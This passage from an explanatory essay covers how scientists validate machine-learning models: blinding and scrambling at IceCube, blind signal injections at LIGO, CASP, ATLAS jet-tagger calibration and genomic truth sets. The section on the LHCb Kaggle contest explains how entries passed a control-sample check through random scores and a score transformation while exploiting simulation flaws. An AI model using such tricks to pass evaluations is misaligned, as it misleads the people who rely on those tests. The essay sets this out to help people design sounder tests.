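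- The team must choose the templates and the formula before it sees the directions. Otherwise it could fit them to a chance pattern in the real sky, which the scrambled skies would not share.
- The trial factor must include every test that could have produced the claimed result.

The argument also covers only whether there is a signal. To work out how many neutrinos the Galaxy emits, the team used simulation to estimate what share of them its selection catches. Errors in the networks or the simulation could make the estimated flux wrong. The flux estimated with the best template was about five times what that template's model predicted. The team could not tell whether the neutrinos came from gas throughout the plane or partly from many separate sources too faint to pick out.

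Later IceCube work has not yet settled the matter. *Time-Integrated Southern-Sky Neutrino Source Searches* (2025) mentions that a separate search using tracks found an excess at 2.7σ, though those data do not cover the centre of the Galaxy. The IceCube Collaboration (2025), in *Measuring the Astrophysical Galactic Plane Neutrino Flux and Searching for Galactic PeVatrons*, combined tracks with an enlarged set of 85,199 cascades. If the 2023 flux is right, the new analysis should typically reach 5.5σ before any trial factor, but the team gave no measured result. A review from September 2026, *Neutrino Astronomy at High Energies* (2026), still describes a detection clearly above 5σ as expected. Such a detection would be only partly independent of the 2023 result, because the new data include the ten years used then.

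Another analysis searches for extra neutrinos in a plain band along the Galactic plane, without theoretical templates. The IceCube Collaboration (2025) has so far published only its expected sensitivity, in *Analysis of the Diffuse Astrophysical Flux from the Galactic Plane*. The analysis models the atmospheric background by simulation instead of scrambling, so the argument above does not apply, and an error in the simulated background could look like a signal.

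### Fake signals

Hiding data can prevent physicists from learning things they need to know. Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a pion decay. An earlier experiment had found the decay to be extremely rare, so his team concentrated on reducing backgrounds. Then they heard that physicists at CERN had seen it at about 100 times the earlier limit. Richter looked in the right part of his own data and found a signal that had been visible from the first day.

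The LUX experiment, which looked for dark matter a mile underground, had a related problem. Only a few stray particles got through its shielding, and its physicists had to study all of them to understand the background. Hiding the signal region might have hidden events they needed. According to Symmetry, they therefore left all the data open and had colleagues outside the analysis add fake events, which they called salting. The analysts did not know which events were real until they had finished. Some physicists object that salting takes up time with fake data, and that blinding generally makes an analysis slower and harder to design.

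Salting is also an injection test, in which researchers add a known artificial signal to see whether the analysis recovers it. At LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, researchers can inject signals into the instrument itself. Each detector compares the lengths of two long arms with mirrors at their ends, and a passing gravitational wave slightly changes the difference between them. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how physicists imitate this effect by pushing a mirror with a laser beam of varying power. The fake signal then passes through the same electronics, calibration and search software as a real one.

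After LIGO's first two confirmed detections, both mergers of black holes, physicists injected ten similar signals into the detectors for each. One search recovered 19 of the 20. The signal it missed was so weak that random noise pushed it below the search's threshold in one detector. A second search, which makes few assumptions about a signal's shape, recovered 28 of 34 injections modelled on the first detection. Injecting signals into the instrument disturbs it, so physicists run most of these tests in software, by adding signals to recorded data. The physical injections show that the software tests give realistic results.

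An injection can also test whether a measurement and its stated uncertainty are right. Physicists injected an artificial background of gravitational waves with 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ of the energy density needed to close the universe, and measured (8.8 ± 0.6) × 10⁻⁵. The pull is the reported value minus the true value, divided by the reported uncertainty. Here it is (8.8 − 8.7) / 0.6, or about 0.17. One small pull is only mildly reassuring. Over many injections, the pulls should average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A larger spread would mean that the stated uncertainties are too small.

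LIGO's physicists knew about all these injections, but in earlier years a small team could also inject signals without telling anyone else. In September 2010, the search found what looked like two dense objects merging. LIGO and its European partner Virgo calculated that noise would produce such an event only about once in 7,000 years. They studied it for months and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the small team had injected the signal.

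This tested the people as well as the software, including how they argued about the evidence and decided to publish. Researchers can test an AI agent the same way. But a collaboration that announced a discovery every time it saw a possible signal would also have passed this test. LIGO measures false alarms separately, by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that any match between them must be a coincidence. Like IceCube's scrambling, this removes the signal but keeps the real noise.

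Recovering a fake signal also shows only that a search can find signals like the injected ones. A model trained on simulated mergers may recover other mergers from the same simulation perfectly and still miss real ones that look different. Fake signals left in the data can also cause confusion. In *Search for gravitational waves from twelve young supernova remnants* (2020), a candidate in the search of one remnant turned out to be an artificial pulsar that LIGO had injected. Biwer and colleagues reported that the first run of the upgraded detectors had no blind injections and that no more were planned.

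### Blind prediction for a whole field

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind test, held every two years since 1994, for teams that predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just determined, or soon will, but have not published. Teams receive only each protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make it up, and submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing which team made which.

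A developer who runs a held-out test knows the answers and could, even by accident, try many versions of a model and report the one that did best. The teams in CASP cannot do this because they do not have the answers yet. They also cannot choose the proteins or the scoring method, or hide a bad result.

AlphaFold2 earned much of its reputation in the 2020 round. Its median score was 92.4 on the main measure, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the protein the prediction puts in roughly the right place. The organisers considered scores around 90 comparable with laboratory methods. One assessor, Andrei Lupas, also included a protein whose structure his own laboratory had failed to work out for about ten years, despite having X-ray data. Starting from AlphaFold2's prediction, his team solved it in half an hour. This was further evidence for the prediction, because a badly wrong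 shape would not have fitted the data.

CASP cannot test every use of such a model. It uses proteins that laboratories have managed to solve, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model can handle proteins with no fixed shape or predict how a mutation changes a protein. CASP also needs a steady supply of answers that somebody will soon know but nobody has published. Few sciences have this. For example, no other laboratory has a true neutrino map to compare with IceCube's.

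### A network that looks everywhere

IceCube's networks selected which events to keep, but people decided beforehand where on the sky to look. Some searches at the Large Hadron Collider also use a network to select where in the data to look. Physicists train it to distinguish the recorded collisions from a sample of pure background, without specifying what a new particle would look like. They then select the collisions it scores as least like background and check whether there are more than expected.

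If the recorded data are also pure background, the two samples differ only by chance, and the network learns those chance differences. When it is tested on the same collisions, it finds an excess even though there is no signal. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (Hein, Nachman and Shih, 2025) compares this to a simpler search that divides the data into 25 squares and reports only the square with the largest excess. If the squares were independent, the chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.01 would be 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. That calculation requires the number of trials, and a network can select collisions in so many ways that there is no obvious number to use.

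Even if physicists choose a neural network's design and every setting while blinded, the network will still fit random fluctuations once they train it on the unblinded data. Hein and colleagues found that, in simulated collisions with no new particle, some networks and decision trees gave p-values of exactly zero when tested on their own training data.

The remedy is to blind the network too, by training it on half the data and testing it on the other half. This gave correct p-values in every case. But each half has fewer collisions, so the network is worse at finding a real signal and the final count is less precise. As a compromise, Hein and colleagues prefer to split the data into five parts, test each part with a network trained on the other four, and add up the counts. This uses all the data, but a large fluctuation can appear in several parts at once, so the networks find it repeatedly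 and the combined p-value can still be too small. Stopping the training early fixed this for neural networks in a simple two-dimensional test, but not for decision trees. In the simulated collisions, stopping early also made the networks worse at finding real signals, because they often learned to recognise the signal only late in training.

Physicists can correct the remaining error by running the complete search, including the training, on many sets of pure background and counting how often an equally strong signal appears. Grosso and colleagues recommend this but warn that it takes a lot of computation. Background alone has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of producing a 5σ signal, so a direct check would require retraining the network millions of times. For ordinary searches, physicists can use formulas to extrapolate from a modest number of runs, but those formulas rely on mathematical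 properties that a flexible network generally lacks.

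## How do physicists test a model on real collisions?

ATLAS physicists trained GN2, their network for identifying jets from bottom quarks, on simulated collisions. They use control samples to find out how it behaves on real ones.

### From tracks to a score

GN2 receives a few properties of the whole jet, such as its momentum, and measurements of up to 40 of its charged-particle tracks. One of these measurements is the impact parameter, the distance by which a track misses the collision point. A large value suggests that the particle came from a later decay. If a jet has more than 40 tracks, the software drops those with the smallest impact parameters relative to their measurement error.

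The network returns four probabilities: that the jet contains a bottom quark (p_b), a charm quark but no bottom quark (p_c), the remains of a tau, a heavy relative of the electron (p_τ), or none of these (p_u). Physicists call the first kind b-jets and the last kind light jets. They combine the probabilities into one score,

D = ln [ p_b / (f_c p_c + f_τ p_τ + (1 − f_c − f_τ) p_u) ],

which compares the probability of a bottom quark with a weighted average of the alternatives. The ATLAS Collaboration set f_c to 0.2 and f_τ to 0.05. A jet with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.03, in the order above, scores ln (0.90 / 0.035), or about 3.2. If the charm and light probabilities changed places, the score would fall to 2.9, because the light probability has more weight in the average.

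Physicists choose the thresholds using simulated top-quark events. The 70% threshold is the score that 70% of simulated b-jets exceed. At this threshold, in real data, GN2 has 3.5 times the charm-jet rejection of its predecessor DL1d and 1.8 times the light-jet rejection, so it lets through about 29% as many charm jets and 56% as many light jets. Simulation had predicted gains of a little over 3 and 1.6, so the improvement carried over to real collisions. How the gain divides between charm and light jets depends partly on the physicists' choice of f_c. They raised it from DL1d's value of 0.018 to take much of the improvement as better charm rejection.

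### Jets whose origin is known

To measure these rates, physicists need real jets they can identify without GN2. A top quark almost always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, so a top quark and its antiparticle (together written tt̄) yield two b-jets. Each W boson can decay into an electron or a muon, plus a neutrino that escapes. In July 2026, ATLAS published a calibration based on such events, *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026). The physicists selected collisions from 2022 and 2023 with exactly one electron, one muon of opposite charge and two jets. Requiring one electron and one muon excludes most Z bosons, which decay into matching pairs.

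According to simulation, both jets are b-jets in only about 58% of the events in the main region, so physicists cannot measure GN2's efficiency just by counting the jets it flags. Suppose that 10,000 events include 5,800 with two b-jets, 3,000 with one and 1,200 with none, and that GN2 flags 68% of b-jets and 1% of other jets. It will then flag both jets in about 2,702 events, one jet in 4,577 and neither in 2,721. The flagged jets make up about half of the 20,000 jets, so a physicist who assumed that all 20,000 were b-jets would report an efficiency of about 50% instead of 68%.

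Even if the 1% is known from elsewhere, these three counts cannot determine four unknowns (the efficiency and the numbers of the three kinds of event). The physicists get extra information from the electron and muon, which are both leptons. When a lepton and a jet come from the same top quark, their combined mass cannot be much above 150 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), the unit physicists use for energy, mass and momentum. The physicists pair each jet with a lepton and put an event in the main region if both combined masses are below 175 GeV. The other events contain more jets of other kinds, and counting them helps determine the composition of the main region.

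A computer fit then estimates the efficiency and the composition together. For each combination of jet momenta and scores, the expected number of events in the main region is

c₁N₁ε₁ε₂ + c₂N₂ε₁m₂ + c₃N₃m₁ε₂ + c₄N₄m₁m₂.

Each N is the simulated number of events of one composition (both jets are b-jets, only the first, only the second, or neither), and c is a correction to it. ε₁ and ε₂ are the chances that b-jets with those momenta get those scores, and m₁ and m₂ are the corresponding chances for other jets. The fit adjusts 20 independent efficiencies and 40 composition corrections to bring the expected counts as close as possible to 390 observed counts. The corrections ranged from 0.66 to 1.30, so the simulated composition was sometimes wrong by about a third. If the physicists had used it without corrections, those errors would have ended up in the efficiencies.

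The physicists also ran a form of injection test, applying the fit to artificial data with known efficiencies and altered compositions, and found negligible bias. But the fit still relies on simulation for how events of each composition divide between the regions, so they repeated it with other simulations and counted the changes in the result as uncertainty.

Physicists divide each measured efficiency by the simulated one to get a scale factor. The scale factors ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the jet's momentum and score. The total uncertainty was smallest, at 0.9%, for jets of 60 to 140 GeV that scored above the strictest threshold. Most of this came from doubts about how to simulate top quarks, and the limited number of real events contributed 0.4%. For b-jets of 20 to 40 GeV in the lowest range of scores, the uncertainty reached 25%.

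### Correcting the simulation

Suppose GN2 flags 70% of b-jets in simulation but 68% in data. Physicists leave the network and its scores alone and change how much each simulated jet counts. A flagged jet gets a weight equal to the scale factor, and an unflagged jet needs a weight of its own, because 32% of real b-jets go unflagged but only 30% of simulated ones:

- flagged: 0.68 / 0.70 = 0.971
- unflagged: (1 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.32 / 0.30 = 1.067

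Out of 1,000 simulated b-jets, the 700 flagged ones now count as 680 and the other 300 count as 320, so the total is still 1,000.

The weight of an event is the product of the weights of its jets. If an analysis requires two flagged b-jets, it keeps 49% of events with two b-jets in the uncorrected simulation (0.70²) but 46.2% in real data (0.68²). Physicists who skipped the correction would expect 6% too many events and might mistake the shortfall in the data for a discovery. A 1% uncertainty in the scale factor also grows to about 2% when it applies to both jets.

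This procedure works on an opaque model because it uses only the model's outputs. ATLAS physicists consider it impractical to correct every input that the simulation gets wrong, but they do not need to know which errors affect the network if they can measure the combined effect.

However, a scale factor is only an average over a class of jets. Physicists assume that it does not depend on which process made the jet, so that a value measured on jets from top quarks also holds for jets from, say, Higgs bosons. They measure it separately for different momenta but average over the jet's other properties. This is the reference-class problem again, and it can show up in the weights. If another process yields b-jets of the same momentum that GN2 flags 80% of the time in simulation, the weights above turn 1,000 jets into about 990, because they were correct for a different mixture of jets. The July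 2026 sample also stops at 400 GeV, although the training data included jets of up to 6,000 GeV.

*A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) describes a more flexible correction that ATLAS physicists have tried on an older tagger. They trained additional networks to shift each simulated b-jet's probabilities, instead of weighting the jets. The shifts are the smallest that make the overall distribution match the data. This method keeps every jet and lets an analysis use any threshold, whereas ordinary scale factors hold only for the thresholds at which physicists measured them. It cannot yet fit the sample's composition at the same time.

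### Rare mistakes are hard to measure

Physicists also need to know how often GN2 mislabels other jets as b-jets. They find charm jets in top-quark pairs where one W boson decays into a lepton and the other into two quarks. Other experiments have shown that about a third of all W decays produce a charm quark. These events typically have four jets. Without using GN2's scores, software matches the jets to the two bottom quarks and the W boson by finding the arrangement that best fits the known masses of the top quark and the W. The physicists then require high GN2 scores for the two supposed b-jets and examine the scores of the other two.

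GN2 rejects charm jets so well that many of the high-scoring jets left in this sample are b-jets, either extra ones or ones that the software wrongly assigned to the W. In *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (2026), the fit increased the simulated number of these b-jets by 56%. Above the strictest threshold, the scale factors for charm jets were 1.34, 1.23, 1.07 and 1.74 in four ranges of momentum, with uncertainties of 12% to 32%. The network therefore seems to mistake real charm jets for b-jets more often than it does simulated ones, but the size of the difference is poorly known. The same fit gave scale factors for b-jets that agreed well with the electron-muon measurement. This agreement is a useful check because the two methods select different events, but it would not reveal an error in the detector model or simulation that both methods share.

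To test GN2 on light jets, physicists use events that produce a jet and a Z boson that decays into two electrons or two muons. GN2 flags so few light jets that its mistakes are hard to see among the genuine b-jets, so the physicists alter the track measurements and give them to a modified version of the tagger. This version flags far fewer b-jets but nearly as many light jets as the normal one. The physicists measure its error rate and apply the result to the normal version, a step that is one of the main sources of uncertainty. In the 2022 and 2023 data, the scale factors for light jets were between 1.3 and 1.5 for most ranges of the score.

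Measuring scale factors will get harder as taggers improve, because physicists will have fewer mistakes to count. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that GN3, the successor to GN2, has about 1.8 times GN2's charm rejection and 2.3 times its light-jet rejection in simulated top-quark events. Physicists will have to measure GN3's scale factors from scratch.

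### When there is no clean sample

Some jets never come in a nearly pure sample. Physicists often want to know whether a jet started as a quark or as a gluon, the particle that binds quarks together, but ordinary collisions produce both. They can still compare two mixtures. Suppose one sample is 70% quark jets and the other 50%, and a network labels 43% of the first and 37% of the second as quark jets. If it does so for a share q of quark jets and a share g of gluon jets, then

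0.7q + 0.3g = 0.43 and 0.5q + 0.5g = 0.37,

so q is 52% and g is 22%. The weak point is knowing the mixtures. If the first sample were really 65% quark jets, the same counts would give 57% and 17%.

In *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025), ATLAS physicists used two methods of this general kind, one of which relies less on simulated mixtures. The scale factors ran from 0.88 to 1.30 for quark jets and from 0.61 to 1.05 for gluon jets, with uncertainties between 10% and 95%. The network is of the same general type as GN2, but the physicists know much less about how it performs, mainly because they lack a good control sample.

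No real sample exists for jets from a particle that nobody has yet observed. Physicists can then distort the simulated inputs within the detector's known errors, or switch to a different simulation, and see how much the model's performance changes. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024) does this for six networks that recognise jets from fast top quarks. With thresholds that kept half the top jets, the best network had a rejection of 156, compared with 47 for a network limited to 15 quantities that experts had designed. But the best performers also had the largest uncertainties, probably because they rely on fine details of the jet, which are the hardest to simulate. A physicist making a precise measurement might reasonably prefer a weaker network with a smaller uncertainty, but the usual performance tables leave out the uncertainty.

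### Simulations can agree and still be wrong

Physicists cannot calculate from first principles the whole process by which a quark becomes a jet, so they simulate it with programs called event generators, which use approximate models. GN2 was trained on events from a generator called Pythia. The ATLAS Collaboration tested GN2 on events in which another program, Herwig, simulated how the jets develop, and on events made entirely by a third, Sherpa. The table's middle columns give GN2's rate of flagging jets in these simulations divided by its rate in the Pythia events, at the 70% threshold. The last column gives scale factors, which are the same ratio for real jets in the 2022 and 2023 data.

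| Jets | Herwig | Sherpa | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Charm | 0.904 | 0.938 | 1.07 to 1.74 |
| Light | 1.000 | 1.013 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

The generators agree to within 2% for b-jets and 10% for charm jets. For light jets, they agree to within about 4% when the 85% threshold is included. ATLAS concludes that GN2, although far more complex than DL1d, depends no more on the generator. This is broadly right, except that for charm jets at the 70% threshold, switching to Herwig changes GN2's rate by 10% and DL1d's by only 5%.

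The last column is more worrying. Its comparison with real data is rough, because the data are from later collisions, the bottom and charm figures are for jets above the strictest threshold, and the light-jet figures cover most ranges of the score. Even so, the simulations differ from one another by a few per cent on light jets, while the real data differ from Pythia by 30% to 50%. For charm jets, the other generators differ from Pythia in the opposite direction from the data. One probable reason is that all three sets of simulated events pass through the same simulated detector, so an error there affects them equally. Comparing generators can show that a model is sensitive to the choice of generator, but not that the simulation is right.

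*A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021) shows how physicists could make this problem worse while trying to solve it. Its network separates jets made by W bosons from ordinary ones. With a threshold that kept 10% of W jets, the network's rejection of ordinary jets differed by about 40% between the generators Pythia and Herwig, and physicists would normally take that gap as the uncertainty. Ghosh and Nachman then trained a second network to identify the generator from the first network's score, and penalised the first network whenever the second succeeded. The gap shrank to about 20%, but the first network lost some performance.

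The gap between Pythia and Sherpa, which was not used in this training, hardly changed. A physicist who had only the first two generators would therefore have halved the stated uncertainty without making the network any more reliable. The same thing happened in a second test, where the network learned to ignore a setting that physicists vary to estimate the error of an approximate calculation. The estimated error fell by at least half, but the difference from a more accurate calculation stayed the same or grew.

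The technique is sound if the uncertainty comes from a quantity that physicists understand and can vary over its full range. Two generators are just two guesses that people happened to make, and the difference between them is informative only if nobody has trained the model to remove it. Ghosh and Nachman add that including Sherpa in the training would not help for long, because some other variation would always be left out.

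### The "Flavours of Physics" contest

Control samples of real data can also mislead if a model can recognise them. In 2015, physicists from LHCb, another CERN experiment, held a public contest to find the best classifier for identifying decays of the tau into three muons. Accepted theory almost entirely forbids this decay, so observing it would be a discovery. More than 700 people competed between July and October for $15,000 in prizes, according to CERN Courier's *LHCb awards physics prizes for its Kaggle competition* (2016).

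Nobody has real examples of the decay, so the training data combined simulated signal with real background. A classifier could therefore do well by learning to tell simulation from reality, which would be useless in a search where all the data are real. As Likhomanneko, Chrząszcz and colleagues describe in *"Flavours of Physics" challenge*, the organisers foresaw this and used a well-studied decay of the D meson as a control sample. They had both real and simulated examples of this decay, and each entry had to give the two sets similar scores. They measured similarity by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, across all scores, between the share of real events below a given score and the share of simulated events below it.

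The control decays did not look much like the tau decays, however, and the organisers had given the contestants plenty of them. That made it possible to cheat in three steps:

1. Train one classifier to recognise control events.
2. Train another on the contest data and let it exploit every flaw in the simulation.
3. Give random scores to events that the first classifier recognises, and use the second for everything else.

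Random scores have the same distribution for real and simulated events, so an entry that uses them passes the check. An entry by Gilles Louppe and Tim Head, submitted outside the competition, led the table for about a month.

A model can pass a check on control events and still exploit the simulation elsewhere, even if nobody intends it. In *Classification with a control channel*, Louppe and Head made up a problem with three variables. One revealed only whether an event was simulated, one was a genuine clue to the signal, and one distinguished control events from the rest. They grew 2,000 small decision trees at random and kept the best one that passed the check. Its AUC was 0.986 on simulated signal and real background, but 0.91 when the signal was real too. By chance, the tree used the third variable to pick out control events, on which it passed the check, and used the first to separate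 simulated from real events everywhere else. The same thing can happen whenever someone tries many models and keeps the highest-scoring one that passes a test.

A simple formula also defeated the check. Vicens Gaitan, a former particle physicist who took part, explains it in *Data Doping* (2016). The organisers had taken the background from masses on either side of the tau's, so a classifier that worked out the mass could separate the two classes almost perfectly. It would be useless in a real search, where background also occurs at the tau's mass. The organisers had a second check, which was meant to catch scores that depended on mass. Gaitan's classifier failed both at first, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.22. He then replaced each score p with

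0.99 p⁵⁰⁰⁰ + 0.01 r,

where r is a random number. The power leaves a score of 0.9999 at about 0.61 but reduces 0.99 to practically zero. Control events rarely had scores that close to 1, so almost nothing remained of their scores except the random part, which was the same for real and simulated events. The distance fell to 0.009, the classifier passed the mass check as well, and its AUC stayed above 0.9999. The organisers noted that the first- and third-placed entries had used this kind of trick.

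The organizers decided to warn the contestants about the problem rather than restart the contest. LHCb later gave one of two special physics prizes to Gaitan for a classifier that broke the rules more usefully. He added a few thousand simulated control events to the training data and labelled them as background. The classifier could then no longer reliably identify signal by detecting that an event was simulated, so exploiting flaws in the simulation helped it less. Its AUC was 0.989, and it passed the checks without the formula. Louppe and Head instead recommend using the control sample to correct the simulation before training. Both remedies assume that the simulation has the same flaws for D mesons as for taus.

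The main lesson for test designers is to use control cases that the model cannot tell apart from the cases of interest. They can check this by trying to train a classifier to separate the two. They should also keep the control data away from whoever builds the model, and avoid choosing between models based on whether they pass the test. Gaitan concluded that a powerful enough learning algorithm will find a way to hack any test that can be hacked.

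The GN2 calibration is much stronger. The network receives only one jet and its tracks, so it cannot use the electron and muon that mark an event as part of the control sample. The control jets are b-jets, the same kind of object that physicists want to find elsewhere. The calibration produces a measured correction with an uncertainty, so there is no passing score to aim for. It still assumes that b-jets from top quarks behave like b-jets from other sources.

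*FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest to measure the rate of Higgs boson production in simulated data. The organisers had distorted the data in six ways, by amounts they kept secret. Each entry had to give a range that would contain the true value 68% of the time. The scoring rewarded narrow ranges but penalised entries whose ranges missed the true value too often and, less severely, those whose ranges contained it too often. The organisers found that contestants could still narrow their ranges by cutting them off at 3, because they knew the true value never exceeded it. Contestants also knew what the six distortions were, and the organisers acknowledge that the contest does not cover biases nobody expects.

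## How is a genomic model tested when the truth is incomplete?

Unlike particle physicists, who get their ground truth from simulation, geneticists get theirs from real DNA, and how much of it they know depends on what they want to claim. They can check which letters a person's DNA contains by sequencing it again on a different machine. To find out whether a variant causes disease, they need to study patients and their relatives, often following them for years. A variant's effect on a gene's activity is even harder to establish, because it depends on the tissue and is often small.

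### How DeepVariant reads DNA

DeepVariant starts with a simple program that scans the genome and keeps every position where enough reads differ from the reference. This program is deliberately permissive, and in one difficult dataset only 8% of its candidates were real variants. After Poplin and colleagues retrained the network on similar data, 99.7% of the variants it reported were real, and the share of real variants found fell only from 92% to 89%.

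The software draws a picture of each candidate, 221 pixels wide and 100 high, with one column for each position in the DNA and the candidate in the middle. The top five rows show the reference, and each row below shows one read. In the original version, a pixel's red value encoded the letter (250 for A, 180 for G, 100 for T and 30 for C), green encoded its quality, and blue encoded which of the two DNA strands the read came from. The software dimmed letters to a fifth of their brightness if they matched the reference, and also dimmed reads that lacked the variant. A variant inherited from one parent therefore appears as a bright stripe down the middle of about half the rows, while random machine errors look more like scattered specks. Later versions use six layers of numbers instead of three colours, according to *Improving variant calling using population data and deep learning*.

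The network returns the probabilities that the person has the variant on neither copy of the chromosome, on one, or on both. Its training began from weights learned on ordinary photographs, and nobody gave it any knowledge of genetics. Unlike GATK's formula, it can account for errors that tend to occur together, because it processes all the reads at once. Poplin's team tested this by comparing the network's predicted error rates with its actual ones. Calls with a predicted error rate of 1 in 1,000 should be wrong about that often, and DeepVariant came much closer to this than GATK did.

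### Building the ground truth

All of these figures depend on knowing the right answer. The Genome in a Bottle Consortium, led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, supplies that answer for seven people. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the consortium built version 4.2.1 of its reference. The consortium sequenced each genome with several technologies that make different errors, ran several variant callers on the data, and used rules written by experts to decide which methods to trust at each position. It left out regions where the methods disagreed and there was no evidence of which was wrong, or where they might all share an error.

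The result is a list of variants and a map of the regions where the list should be complete. Outside those regions, a variant caller's output doesn't affect its score.

The consortium also requires that, when a good caller's result differs from the reference, the caller is wrong at least half the time. Volunteers inspected a sample of these differences using a draft of the reference. The draft was right in 433 of 452 cases in regions that the previous version had covered and in 422 of 463 cases in newly added regions. Wagner's team also used an older laboratory method to check variants in 21 difficult genes, which confirmed 1,516 variants and contradicted 5.

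However, the reference is not fully independent of the models it is used to test. The consortium used both DeepVariant and GATK to find variants in some of its data. If DeepVariant made a mistake there that no other evidence exposed, the mistake could enter the reference, and a model that repeated it would be scored as correct.

### Blind contests

In 2016 precisionFDA, a platform run by the US Food and Drug Administration, held a contest on two of these genomes. The answers for HG001 were public, but those for HG002 were not. DeepVariant, trained only on HG001, won the award for single-letter variants with an F1 of 99.95% on HG002. In a later independent test, *Comparison of three variant callers for human whole genome sequencing*, DeepVariant was again the most accurate, but its F1 for single-letter variants was only 98.1%. The testers had followed the developers' published instructions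 and thought data filtering and software settings probably affected the results.

The 2016 answers mostly covered DNA that is easy to read. *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2* (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) scored the same winning entries again, unchanged, using the newer reference, which includes harder regions. Their error rates for single-letter variants rose by as much as ten times.

A second contest, in 2020, attracted 64 entries from 20 teams. The organisers scored the entries on HG002's parents. The test was only partly blind, because the teams had the answers for HG002, who shares half his DNA with each parent, and older answers for the easy parts of the parents' genomes were already public. To look for overfitting, Olson and colleagues divided each entry's error rate on the parents by its error rate on the son. The median ratio was 1.06 for entries that used the most common kind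 of short reads, but the best long-read entries, all of which used machine learning, had higher ratios. Differences in data quality among the three people also affect this ratio. For one technology it fell below 1, probably because the parents' DNA had been read more times than the son's.

Overall scores hid large differences here too. The best entry based on short reads, which used a statistical method instead of deep learning, had an F1 of 0.997 overall but 0.969 in hard-to-map regions. Two versions of DeepVariant, designed for different machines, scored 99.57% and 99.64% on single-letter variants, yet their performance differed more than a hundredfold in some kinds of region. A laboratory interested in a particular gene should therefore look at the score for similar DNA.

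### Where the reference is silent

For HG002, version 4.2.1 of the benchmark omits the X and Y chromosomes and covers 92% of the rest of the standard reference sequence. The gaps are mostly in regions where variant callers have the most trouble, such as long repeats and segments that some people have extra copies of. Of 159 medically relevant genes that are hard to map, 49 are less than 90% covered.

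Poplin and colleagues' results suggest how much this can matter. The version of DeepVariant that made 4,652 errors on HG002 made about 110,000 on an artificial genome, combined from two cell lines, whose answers include harder regions. DeepVariant still beat its rivals, and some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the answers, since Wagner's team found that the sequencing behind them had introduced false insertions and deletions. But even for single-letter variants, errors rose from 1,104 to 63,685.

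*A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* (Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues, August 2026) presents a nearly complete sequence of both copies of HG002's chromosomes, with no detectable errors in 99.4% of it. It covers about 700 million more letters outside the sex chromosomes than the old reference, version 4.2.1. In the non-duplicated regions that both references cover reliably, they differed on only 219 variants, and nearly all of those were errors in version 4.2.1. The old reference was therefore very accurate in the regions it covered, and its main problem was the regions it left out.

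The new benchmark has limits too. HG002's cells keep mutating in culture, so the sequence describes one batch of DNA at one time. Researchers also have the fewest independent technologies for checking the sequence in the hardest regions. And HG002 is one man of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, and the consortium's other genomes come from people of European, Ashkenazi or Han Chinese ancestry.

### Checking a family instead

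Geneticists can find errors without ground truth by sequencing a trio, meaning a child and both parents. Suppose both parents have a C on both copies at some position, and the child appears to have a C and a T. Either the child has a new mutation or the software has misread the DNA of one of the three people. A child typically has fewer than a hundred new single-letter mutations across the genome, so when thousands of variants break the rules of inheritance, most of them must be errors.

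Lin, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of GATK and DeepVariant by trio sequencing*, tried this on patients at a hospital in Taiwan. In 77 families, 3.09% of DeepVariant's variants broke the rules of inheritance, compared with 5.25% of GATK's. In three more families, an unrelated person replaced a parent whose blood was unavailable, and the rate rose to between 18% and 20% for both callers. The check can therefore detect a wrong genotype, but not very often, since an unrelated person's DNA was still consistent with the child's at about four in five variants.

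A caller that reported no variants would also pass the check perfectly. DeepVariant reported fewer variants per person than GATK, about 85,000 against 97,000, so its lower rate could have come from missing real ones. Lin and colleagues had some evidence against this, because DeepVariant found 62 of the 63 disease-causing variants in the patients, while GATK found 61.

Trios also don't reveal a mistake the software makes in all three people. If it wrongly reports one C and one T for everyone, the family looks consistent. To reduce this problem, *A draft human pangenome reference* counts a trio only where the child's genotype differs from at least one parent's. Larger families also help, because a single child inherits only two of the parents' four copies of each chromosome. *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* uses a large family to follow all four.

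*The Platinum Pedigree* (Kronenberg, Olson and colleagues) used inheritance in a large family to build a new set of answers. The paper reports that retraining DeepVariant on them cut its genotyping errors by about 34%. Gaps in the old answers had therefore affected training as well as testing. For the same reason, *Pangenome-aware DeepVariant* trained its model on both the family's answers and the complete HG002 genome, and kept another person's genome for testing.

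### Does the variant cause disease?

A missense variant replaces one amino acid in a protein. Everyone carries thousands of them, and most are harmless. AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model, scores all 71 million possible missense variants in human proteins from 0 to 1. *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (Cheng, Novati and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team adapted AlphaFold and trained it to separate variants that are common in humans or other primates, which they treated as harmless, from variants that nobody has seen, which they treated as harmful. These labels are crude because many unseen variants are harmless, but they let the team reserve doctors' verdicts for testing. On ClinVar, a public database of variants that laboratories have classified, AlphaMissense had an AUC of 0.940.

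Even this test is not quite independent, because laboratories often classify a variant as harmless when it is common, and AlphaMissense learned from the same information. Other tools have a bigger problem because their developers trained them on databases later used to test them.
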